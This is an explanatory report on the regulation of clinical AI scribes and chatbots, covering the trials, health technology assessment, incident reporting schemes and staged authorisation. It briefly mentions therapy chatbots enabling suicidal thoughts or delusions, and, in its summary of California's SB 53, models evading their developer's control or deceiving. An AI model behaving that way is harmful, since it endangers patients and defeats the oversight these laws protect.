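The Royal College of General Practitioners' 2025 survey provides indirect evidence on whether approved tools replace unapproved ones. About 17% of GPs used a tool that their practice supplied, and roughly a quarter of these (4% of all GPs) also used one they had found themselves, compared with about 13% of the remaining GPs. A supplied tool therefore does not always replace the others. This does not show that approved tools encourage unapproved use, because GPs who are enthusiastic about AI may use more tools of both kinds.

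Approval can also reduce the number of unapproved users without changing what anyone does. If a hospital adopts the chatbot that 300 of its doctors already use, it has 300 fewer unapproved users, even if those doctors ask the same questions and check the answers no more carefully. Approval helps patients only if the hospital uses its new access to test the tool, train staff or monitor the output.

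A fairer test would introduce the approved tool on some wards before others and anonymously survey staff on all the wards, before and after, about their AI use on personal phones as well as hospital computers. The survey would need separate questions for each task. Staff might move their note-writing to an approved scribe but keep asking a personal chatbot about treatment, because a scribe that only summarises is not meant to answer those questions.

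## Health technology assessment of tools that keep changing

When a hospital approves a scribe, it decides that the risk is acceptable. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the usual way to judge separately whether the scribe is worth having. Assessors compare a technology with what clinicians would otherwise do, and estimate how much better patients or staff fare and at what cost. An assessment takes months, and the supplier may change the model before it is finished.

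### How an assessment works

An assessment body first chooses a topic. A manufacturer may propose its product, a ministry may commission a report, or the body may pick the subject itself. The body then writes a scope that defines the population, technology, comparator and outcomes. For an outpatient AI scribe, the population might be adults attending hospital clinics, the technology a named product at a stated version, and the comparator a clinician typing the note. The outcomes might include time spent on notes, burnout and errors in signed notes.

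The choice of comparator can change the result of an assessment. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%. A hospital that already employs human scribes may therefore save little clinician time by switching to software, but it may save money. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that at UW Health in Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 after an AI scribe was introduced, and costs fell by $4.4 million.

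Assessors then gather the evidence, giving most weight to randomised trials, and build an economic model to estimate costs and effects that nobody measured directly. For a drug, the model often counts quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by the patient's health. An AI scribe mainly saves staff time, so assessors have to assume how clinicians use that time. Clinicians might see another patient, talk longer with the same one or go home earlier. Only seeing another patient clearly increases the amount of care.

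Finally, a committee weighs the results and their uncertainty. It may recommend routine use, use while researchers collect more data, or no use.

### Where a personal chatbot drops out

In the earlier example, a doctor asks a personal chatbot which kidney tablets to stop. The chatbot's maker has little reason to submit it for assessment, since it already has users and would have to make a medical claim that could turn the product into a medical device. An assessment body can start without the manufacturer. *For NHS decision makers*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), says that NICE guidance can cover products already in use in the NHS, so informal adoption does not in itself rule out assessment. But a manufacturer normally supplies trial data, a price and a technical description, and without its involvement assessors depend on what outsiders have published.

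Defining the scope of the assessment is a bigger obstacle. Assessors could limit it to one use, such as checking discharge medicines for older patients with kidney disease, but a doctor may ask the same chatbot about a rash an hour later. The comparator is also unclear, because without the chatbot the doctor might have phoned a colleague, used a search engine, opened an approved reference or tried another chatbot. The chatbot could be safer than a hurried web search but more dangerous than a call to the ward pharmacist, so an assessment using only one of these comparators would mislead doctors who had the other available.

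A doctor might be using a different model under the same product name by the time the assessment committee met. The economic evaluation would also have gaps. A free account costs the hospital nothing to buy, so the evaluation would depend mainly on the harm from wrong answers, which nobody has counted.

### What the assessment bodies have published

Assessment bodies have published a lot about AI in healthcare, but much of it is advice, early warning or evidence standards rather than judgements on individual products. NICE's *Real patients, real lives* describes a pathway from early use, for promising technologies that still need evidence, to routine adoption. Early use guidance replaced NICE's earlier early value assessment. NICE also has an evidence standards framework, which sets out the kinds of evidence a digital product should have. Citeline's *UK’s NICE Outlines Standards That AI and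 Data-Driven Medtech Should Meet* reports that NICE extended the framework to AI-based products. A supplier can use the framework to plan a study, but meeting its standards is not the same as receiving a NICE recommendation.

In its guidance for hospitals, NHS England promised a consistent approach to evaluating scribes in early 2026. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (NHS England, 2026), last updated in April, still lists guidance on evaluation and monitoring among documents due in 2026 and 2027. Hospitals that measure benefit before that guidance is published have to choose their own outcomes, which makes their results hard to combine.

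France's assessment body, the Haute Autorité de santé, has concentrated on how professionals use these tools. Its *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2025) groups its advice under the verbs comprehend, ascertain, rate and exchange. Valois, Marc and Collignon (2025), in *Premières clefs d'usage de l'IA générative en santé*, explain that the body took up the subject on its own initiative, reviewed the literature and consulted organisations in the field. In February 2026 it published a guide to AI in care settings, produced with the French data protection regulator, CNIL (Haute Autorité de santé, 2026). A doctor with a personal chatbot can apply this kind of advice without waiting for anyone to assess the product, but the advice doesn't provide that chatbot's error rate on a particular topic, such as kidney tablets.

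Canada's Drug Agency put AI for notetaking among the five technologies on its 2025 Watch List (*New Watch List Spotlights Advances and Issues in Artificial Intelligence Use*). The list is a form of horizon scanning, which alerts health systems to technologies that may soon matter. According to McCool's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, the agency's guidance on AI in health technology assessment (HTA) covers AI that extracts research data from health records. It does not cover the tools clinicians use with patients.

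Quebec's health ministry asked the province's assessment institute, INESSS, for an overview of AI transcription software as a class, with no manufacturer required to submit a product. *AI-based speech transcription software in health and social services* (Bachatene and Jobin, 2026) provides that overview and sets out what the ministry should consider before deploying the software on a large scale.

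The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American non-profit that evaluates digital health products, reached the clearest conclusions about benefit. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), it expected scribes to become one of the fastest technology adoptions in the history of healthcare. It judged that scribes probably reduce burnout but that their financial effect is unclear, as its *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies* explains. Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribes Help With Burnout, But Financial Impact Unclear* (2025) adds that the institute found limited evidence of time savings, and that some physicians used scribes heavily while others used them for only some visits. The institute drew on interviews and meetings with health system leaders, experts and AI companies, so much of its evidence came from people who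 had bought or sold scribes. Its report came out in March 2025, before any of the randomised trials described below.

### What the randomised trials measured

Three trials of scribes, published in 2025 and 2026, give the best evidence on time and burnout.

| Trial | Participants and comparator | Time | Burnout | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 physicians; DAX, Nabla or usual care | Note time down 9.5% with Nabla; no significant change with DAX | Modest improvements in survey scores with both | Physicians reported significant inaccuracies "occasionally" |
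| Afshar and Baumann | 66 practitioners; Abridge, with those still waiting for it as controls | About 20 fewer minutes in notes per eight-hour day | High work exhaustion down from 56.1% to 35.4% | Average accuracy 4.44 out of 5 in sampled notes |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 160 clinicians; two scribes, each clinician trying both | 3.2 fewer minutes a day in notes with one scribe than with the other | Lower with both, no meaningful difference between them | Not among the reported outcomes |

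Lukac, Turner and colleagues ran the largest trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and Microsoft's DAX Copilot in 33.5%. Because the averages include many visits without a scribe, the time saved per visit with one may be larger. The researchers want bigger trials to confirm the improvements in burnout, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says the effects on quality and cost of care have not yet been measured.

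This trial could detect a serious error only if somebody noticed it. Physicians recorded one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. If serious errors were as common in these drafts as in those from the scribe that Taylor and colleagues studied in California (5.3% of rated notes), about 800 drafts would have contained one. Physicians may have corrected nearly all of them, or some may have stayed in the record unnoticed. A survey of how often physicians saw inaccuracies cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

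In the Wisconsin trial, practitioners joined in three waves in random order, and those still waiting served as controls. The reduction in note time remained when the researchers removed extreme values, but the reduction in work outside clinic hours was no longer statistically significant. The hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial, and the supplier contributed nothing.

Afshar and Baumann also had an AI model score 7,966 randomly sampled notes. A sample of that size should contain some rare errors, but they may barely change the average score. If 40 of those notes fell from 5 to 1 for accuracy, the average would drop by only 0.02. Reviewers could have found such errors by comparing the lowest-scoring notes with the recordings, though the earlier experiments on AI checkers suggest that the model would have given some incomplete notes a good score.

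The trial in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) had no group working without a scribe. It is good evidence that one product saved more time than the other, but weaker evidence that either reduced burnout, because burnout scores can improve over a few months for other reasons. The researchers measured satisfaction, burnout and efficiency, so a dangerous error in a note would have affected the results only if it annoyed the clinician or took time to fix.

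A trial designed to find rare harm would have to be much larger than the UCLA trial, which had about 24,000 visits in each group. Suppose errors in notes seriously harm one patient in every 10,000 visits, and an AI scribe doubles that rate. A trial would need about 235,000 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Somebody would also have to recognise each harm and trace it to a note, perhaps months later.

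### Why weaker studies report larger benefits

Before-and-after studies are cheaper than trials and often produce more striking results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 263 clinicians at six American health systems. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, but the study had no comparison group.

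A tool's estimated benefit can shrink considerably when its users are compared with non-users. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users in the same setting. Subtracting the non-users' reduction leaves a saving of 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, per visit.

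Large totals can also hide small individual savings. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a report that scribes saved more than 7,000 Kaiser Permanente physicians nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks, which is less than 14 minutes per physician per week.

Clinicians' own estimates tend to be even higher. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* cites a survey in which physicians reported saving 64 minutes a day. But *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, and those perceptions were not associated overall with the measured changes.

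The physicians may have noticed a real benefit other than saved time, such as having less to remember during a visit. Rebecca Mishuris was the senior author of a study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. She says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Clinicians in all these studies also knew when they had a scribe, and enthusiasm for it could have made their survey answers more favorable.

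Reviews of the evidence are cautious. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty, with a range that includes both a large reduction in time and a moderate increase. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. None systematically compared how well AI-written and human-written notes preserved the patient's story, and none reported results by language and demographic group. Some of the organisations involved may have measured these things privately.

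### A worked sum: 40 minutes saved, or 20

According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, NHS England says scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. A scribe that saves a doctor two minutes of writing on each of 20 consultations a day would save 40 minutes. If the doctor spends one minute carefully reviewing each draft, the net saving falls to 20 minutes.

Suppose also that the doctor works 200 clinic days a year and that 3% of drafts contain an important error, as in the earlier example of the scribe that writes 1,000 notes. The scribe then writes 4,000 drafts a year, 120 of them with an important error. In the table, careful review catches 80% of those 120 drafts and a quick skim catches half.

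| How the doctor reviews each draft | Net time saved per day | Flawed notes filed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it carefully for one minute | 20 minutes | 24 |
| Skims it for 30 seconds | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Signs it unread | 40 minutes | 120 |

If a study measured only time, doctors who signed the scribe's notes without reading them would appear to benefit most, because electronic records log how long a note is open. Counting edits would not show how carefully doctors check the drafts. In the Gold Coast trial of an outpatient scribe, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of drafts unchanged on average, which could reflect good drafts or little checking.

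The distortion also affects the economic model. If the licence costs £1,200 a year, each hour of the doctor's time saved costs £18 with careful review and £9 without any review. If the true saving were 12 seconds per consultation, as in the comparison with non-users, each hour saved would cost £90. A model that leaves out the cost of errors in filed notes will make the scribe look like the best value when doctors review its notes least carefully. A full assessment would also count errors in the notes that doctors write themselves, since the scribe may prevent some of those.

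*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter in simulated consultations without a scribe and 11.2% with one. However, the whole encounter, including review and editing, was not significantly shorter. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, calls this "displacement of burden", meaning that work moves from writing to checking. Checking may still be easier than writing, but assessors should time it separately and count time as saved only if the signed notes stay accurate.

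### Assessing a class of tools, or a task

Product assessments go out of date quickly. UCLA's trial ended in January 2025 but was not published until that November. In Wisconsin, the supplier could update the scribe without telling the hospital, so the product might not have behaved the same way in week 15 as in week 2. The trial team watched for sudden shifts in daily documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods. This could detect doctors spending longer on notes, but it might miss an update that made the scribe leave out allergies more often.

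Assessors could instead study a class of tools, such as all scribes that draft notes for a clinician to review. One report would then serve many hospitals and would not become obsolete as soon as a tool was updated. Each supplier would also avoid the cost of a separate assessment.

Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation that promotes digital health, offered primary care clinicians a choice of pre-qualified AI scribes. It also commissioned an independent evaluation covering 12,019 of these clinicians between June 2025 and February 2026. *Benefits Evaluation Reports* describes lower administrative burden, more timely documentation and more attention to patients.

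Even a programme of that size misses tools that clinicians get elsewhere. Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026) reports that Heidi was not on Infoway's list and that 79% of Heidi's Canadian users were content with the free version.

The main weakness of assessing a class of tools is that results may not apply from one model to another. Chowdhury and colleagues found that two AI scribes saved the same clinicians different amounts of time on the same kind of work. Differences in errors can be larger. In tests by Fox and colleagues, one product kept leaving out diagnoses, and an average across the class would make that product look safer than it is.

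The published evidence also comes from a narrow part of the market. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, 86% of the 141 scribe users used Heidi. The trials that named their products tested DAX, Nabla and Abridge. A British assessor who applied those trial results to GPs would be assuming that Heidi performs like three products bought by American hospitals. In the survey, 32% of the GPs who used scribes reported errors often or always.

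Assessors could reasonably evaluate benefits for the whole class of tools and errors for each product. Whether doctors value having a draft note probably depends little on the model version, so one good trial may stay useful for years. But the version does affect how often the draft omits an allergy, so each product could be tested on the same set of recorded consultations, under independent supervision, after every substantial update. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) quotes researchers who consider independent, vendor-neutral evaluations of note quality essential before large-scale use.

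Assessors could test chatbots on a specific task, such as checking discharge medicines for patients with kidney disease. They could give the same cases to several widely used models and compare the answers with those of a ward pharmacist and of doctors using an approved reference. No company would need to submit its product, and a doctor with a personal account could use the result. If every model missed the need for repeat blood tests, the assessors could warn against relying on any of them for that task. A good result would be harder to use, because it would apply only to the models and versions tested, and the doctor might be using a different one.

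## Incident reporting and device vigilance

The trials of AI scribes were too small to detect rare harm, so health systems rely partly on staff to report it once a tool is in use. One detailed report can reveal a danger that nobody tested for, but only if someone notices the error, connects it with the software and tells an organisation that can act.

### From a missing allergy to a safety alert

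Suppose a hospital's AI scribe, a registered medical device, leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a clinic letter. A GP with no other record of the allergy prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. Somebody then has to establish that the patient mentioned the allergy in clinic and that the scribe, not the doctor, left it out.

In England, staff would record the event in the hospital's incident system, which feeds a national database, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE). NHS England also wants concerns about medical devices reported to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA says this reporting is good practice for healthcare organisations, not a legal duty.

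The manufacturer has a legal duty to report serious incidents. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* defines these as incidents that led, or might lead, directly or indirectly to death, a serious deterioration in somebody's health or a serious public health threat. The manufacturer must report within 15 calendar days of learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death or for a serious deterioration that its risk analysis did not cover, and 2 days for a serious public health threat.

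The manufacturer then investigates and sends a final report, which has no fixed deadline. If the manufacturer decides that an incident the MHRA has passed on does not meet the criteria, it must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule it. Manufacturers must also watch for significant increases in the number or severity of incidents.

The MHRA looks for patterns across reports. According to an MHRA guide, the agency can publish safety information about the device or issue a National Patient Safety Alert to the health service. The MHRA's *What happens after you report?* says that the scheme is meant to give early warning and that a report will not always bring an immediate change.

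This process can start even if the scribe has not crashed. In its *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, the MHRA expects most harm from medical software to be indirect, such as a delayed diagnosis after someone relies on a wrong result. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) includes therapy chatbots enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions among its examples of serious incidents. British device law can therefore deal with behavioural failures if the product is a medical device.

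The rules cover some errors that cause no harm. If a user's check before use prevents a serious injury, the manufacturer must still report the incident, even if its instructions called for that check. By the same reasoning, a dangerous omission that a doctor notices before signing the note could be reportable.

### Software that is not a device

| System | Who reports | Software that is not a device |
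|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card, UK | Clinicians and the public may; device manufacturers must report to the MHRA separately | Outside the scheme's stated scope, and the supplier has no vigilance duties |
| Local incident systems and LFPSE, England | NHS staff | Staff can record any patient safety event, whatever software contributed |
| MAUDE, United States | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; clinicians and patients may | No duty to report |
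| Device vigilance, European Union | Manufacturers must; national authorities encourage clinicians and patients | No duty to report |

MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists medical devices, "including software, apps, and artificial intelligence", among the products the scheme covers. In 2025 the regulator urged GPs to report every suspected inaccuracy in AI tools used in clinical practice, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

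Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, many AI scribes that produce summaries fall outside medical device law. A GP who follows the 2025 advice might now send a Yellow Card report about a scribe whose supplier has no legal duty to investigate.

LFPSE has the widest scope of the four because it collects events in patient care, whatever product was involved. A hospital can therefore use it to record harm from a consumer chatbot's advice. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* makes recording mandatory in certain circumstances and strongly encourages it in all others, but the record does not oblige the chatbot's maker to do anything.

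In the United States, device reports go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the danger requires urgent action.

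The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is replacing MAUDE with a single adverse event platform for all the products it regulates. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) dates the launch to 11 March, and the FDA planned to include device reports by the end of May. The new platform publishes reports in near real time and is easier to search. Reporting duties have not changed, and they still do not apply to a general chatbot or to decision support software that meets the four conditions for exclusion from device law.

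The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers the same reporting deadlines of two, ten and 15 days as British law. The regulation's definition of an incident includes a malfunction, a deterioration in performance and a user's error that the design made more likely.

Some American reporting schemes are broader. In August 2026 ECRI, the patient safety organisation that ranked chatbot misuse as the top technology hazard, explicitly opened its reporting network to AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI's engineers investigate each report and can issue hazard alerts. ECRI has no legal power to make suppliers cooperate.

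Medicare, the federal insurance programme, gives clinicians credit towards their quality scores for adding an AI field to their incident reporting systems. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* reproduces the definition, which covers "any electronic tool that is being used to support clinical decision making". That wording appears to include a chatbot on a doctor's phone.

### How a chatbot's error disappears

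In the earlier example, a doctor asks a personal chatbot about the tablets of a patient with worsening kidney function. Suppose the chatbot wrongly confirms that the patient can keep taking a blood pressure tablet and does not mention a repeat blood test. The doctor follows the advice, and ten days later the patient returns with dangerously high potassium.

The admitting team reads the discharge letter and sees a prescribing error by the doctor who signed it. Doctors made such errors long before chatbots existed, so nobody has a reason to look for another cause. If the team reports the event, it enters LFPSE as another discharge medication error.

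Pennsylvania's experience suggests that this happens in practice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), from the state's Patient Safety Authority, describes a search of the Authority's reporting system that found very few events that AI had caused or contributed to. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed.

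The authority suspects it is missing events. Its analysts may overlook a report that mentions neither AI nor the product's name, and staff do not always know that software uses AI. A wrong recommendation may also be noticed only much later. The authority now asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the software, which helps only if they know AI was involved.

If a doctor remembers using a chatbot before an incident, the investigator still needs to see the question and the answer. Both may be in the doctor's chat history, but the hospital cannot open it and the doctor can delete it. Asking the chatbot again is a poor substitute, because the second answer may be safe even if the first was not. Records can also be missing when the tool was an approved AI scribe, because the hospital may already have deleted the recording.

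The investigator may also be unable to identify the model. A manufacturer's report to the MHRA must include the device's unique identifier if it has one, but a chatbot that is not a device does not need one. The company might have changed the model between the patient's discharge and return. Two reports about the same product could then describe different models, and the problem might already be fixed in the later one. Ekstrom wants scribe suppliers to disclose changes to their underlying models as part of routine monitoring, which would help investigators match errors to model versions.

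The chatbot's maker is probably not a device manufacturer, so the 15-day reporting limit would not apply. The doctor can complain to the company, which may correct the answer, but health regulators may never learn of the error.

The doctor also has a personal reason to leave the chatbot out of the report, because mentioning it would mean admitting to unapproved use and perhaps a data breach. The doctor could report the wrong prescription but attribute it to a busy shift. The hospital might then send a reminder about kidney function while other doctors keep using the same chatbot.

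Staff are even less likely to report an error they catch in time. In a comment on Pulse's article, Dylan Summers, a GP who does not use AI scribes, asked why anyone would report correcting an AI draft, since he would not report himself for correcting his own. Unlike one doctor's slip, however, a scribe's error may recur in thousands of consultations.

Summers is right that reporting every correction would be impractical. The doctor in the earlier time-saving example signs 4,000 drafts a year, of which 3% (120) contain an important error. At ten minutes each, reporting them all would take 20 hours a year. Few doctors would do it, and if they did, the regulator would struggle to read all the reports.

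### Five reports in twelve months

In 2025 the MHRA told Pulse that it had searched its Yellow Card database and found no reports about AI scribes. HSJ (2026) reported that the regulator had received five in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files and patients' consent to the product's use. Only the incorrect information is clearly a behavioural failure, and the MHRA did not say how many of the five reports involved it.

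Experts told HSJ that they would have expected more reports, given how widely GPs use scribes. They said many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Hugh Harvey, founder of the health technology consultancy Hardian Health, blamed a lack of awareness and "the friction involved" in reporting.

Some of that friction came from the reporting website. HSJ entered the names of all 23 scribe suppliers then on NHS England's registry, and the site recognised only three. The MHRA said people could use a separate form for the others, then added all 20 after HSJ asked about them. Nobody knows how many clinicians had given up when they could not find their product.

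Five reports could mean that scribes rarely cause serious problems or that people rarely report them. The invented figures below show why the number of reports is not enough to determine which is true.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed in a year | 60 | 6 |
| Share of harms that staff report | 5% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 3 | 3 |

Scribe A harms ten times as many patients, but a regulator would receive, on average, the same number of reports about each scribe. A reporting rate of 5% is plausible, because estimates for hospital incidents of all kinds are often below 10%. The number of reports also varies by chance. If staff independently report each of scribe A's 60 annual harms with a probability of 5%, the regulator will receive no reports in about one year in 20.

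Unapproved use would probably lower the reporting rate. If a chatbot that staff used through personal accounts harmed 60 patients and they reported 1% of those harms, the most likely number of reports would be zero.

To compare the safety of two products, a regulator needs to know how many consultations each was used in, even if every harm is reported. Sixty harms in six million consultations is a rate of one in 100,000, while six harms in 60,000 is one in 10,000. Suppliers usually know how often clinicians use their products, so the regulator could ask them for that figure, but it would still have to estimate how many harms went unreported.

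Surveys provide some evidence that AI errors are more common than reports suggest. ECRI asked 124 American hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance about AI. Pennic reports that 31% had encountered an output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, but Pennic's article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure that errors had occurred or had reached patients. The survey covered AI of all kinds, so it does not show how common errors are with AI scribes in Britain.

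Reviewing a tool's outputs uncovers far more errors than waiting for people to report them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

But a harmful recommendation does not always harm the patient. A later trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. The number of Yellow Cards may therefore be low partly because serious harm is rare, even if scribes make many errors.

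### AI reports in the FDA's database

MAUDE holds many more reports about AI than the Yellow Card scheme has received about scribes, but they are hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices in a dataset of 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports (63%). These products may be less reliable than others, or their manufacturers may report more diligently.

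*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* describes a similar concentration. The 489 reports the FDA had received concerned only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those in the study. As the calculation above shows, the absence of reports about the other devices is weak evidence that they are safe.

Many reports lack basic facts. In Babic and colleagues' sample, none included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not include whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients.

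The categories can also be misleading. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports suggested that the device had contributed. In another case, heart analysis software gave a patient a falsely reassuring result and the manufacturer reported an injury. The manufacturer then investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It found that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI and 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. If experts could not always tell whether AI had contributed to a problem with a known AI device, they have little chance of recognizing a chatbot's role in a discharge error when the report does not mention one.

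Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* examined 266 AI safety events from six years of MAUDE reports. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Sixteen per cent of the reports described harm to a patient. Problems with how people used the device made up a larger share of the harmful events than of the others, so investigating only the algorithm would miss an important cause.

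Babic and colleagues object mainly that the reporting system handles events one at a time. Suppose software tells 100 patients that each has an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The software is badly wrong about the group, but any one of the 70 healthy patients could have been among the expected 20%, so none of them has an obvious malfunction to report. The same problem arises with an AI scribe that omits more allergies for patients with one accent than for those with another.

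These studies mostly concern devices that predate the clinical use of large language models, so they do not show how well MAUDE would handle a scribe. Reports sometimes lead to action. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices (4.8%) had been recalled.

Reports involving AI are also hard to find in the Australian adverse event database. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, it has no search terms for AI, so researchers have to search for "software" and read the results to find the relevant events.

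### The HSSIB investigation

In August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. Representatives of national bodies, among others, had told it about possible risks.

HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports that adoption of scribes was outpacing understanding of their safety implications, and that national work had focused more on efficiency than on risk to patients. HSSIB also saw signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that they were identifying new risks.

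The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults. It will examine how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for the scribes' safety. HSSIB plans to apply an analysis method developed for AI systems in general and expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

HSSIB can interview staff and has invited patients, families and clinicians to contact it, so it does not have to wait for Yellow Cards. A doctor may be more willing to describe unapproved use to HSSIB than to an employer, because HSSIB does not assign blame and the law restricts what it can disclose from its investigations. But the scope leaves out general practice, where scribes are already widespread, and does not mention chatbots.

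HSSIB has found similar weaknesses in how hospitals learn about electronic prescribing systems, which they buy and manage themselves. *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* says that lessons often spread through informal networks and may not reach every organisation. Approving a system therefore does not ensure that a hospital hears about errors at other hospitals.

### Incident duties on AI developers

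Newer laws require some AI developers to report incidents, whether or not their products are medical devices. The EU's AI Act, which comes closest to covering clinical errors, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the models behind the leading chatbots probably exceed.

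Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health. A single patient's death after a chatbot's wrong advice could qualify. The company would have to learn of the death before it could report it, and a doctor using a personal account has no duty under the Act to tell the company. The company could also argue that the doctor's decision was the real cause.

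The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, but it adds little to the reporting of clinical errors. For medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device vigilance rules already cover injuries. General chatbots and scribes that only summarise are not normally high-risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold for harm. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. They must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

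The harm must also arise in particular ways, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Wrong advice about kidney tablets would not qualify even if it seriously injured 60 patients. An ordinary clinical error also does not fit the law's other types of critical incident, such as injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk.

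New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets the same kinds of incident and gives large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, 72 hours to report them. A developer that learned its general chatbot was giving dangerous advice about kidney tablets could probably correct the answer without telling a regulator in either state.

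## Staged authorisation and monitoring in use

Incident reports probably miss most of the harm that AI tools cause, and testing a tool before purchase covers only the version tested. The main British proposal for addressing both problems is to authorise AI products in stages and keep checking them for as long as they are in use. It comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

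### What the commission recommended

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation only after performing safely with real patients. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first sites could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

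Patients at those first sites would accept more uncertainty so that later patients had better evidence. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, later patients lose that benefit, because the evidence will be about a version that nobody uses. Staged authorisation therefore needs a rule for updates, and the commission wants manufacturers to be able to agree planned changes with the MHRA in advance.

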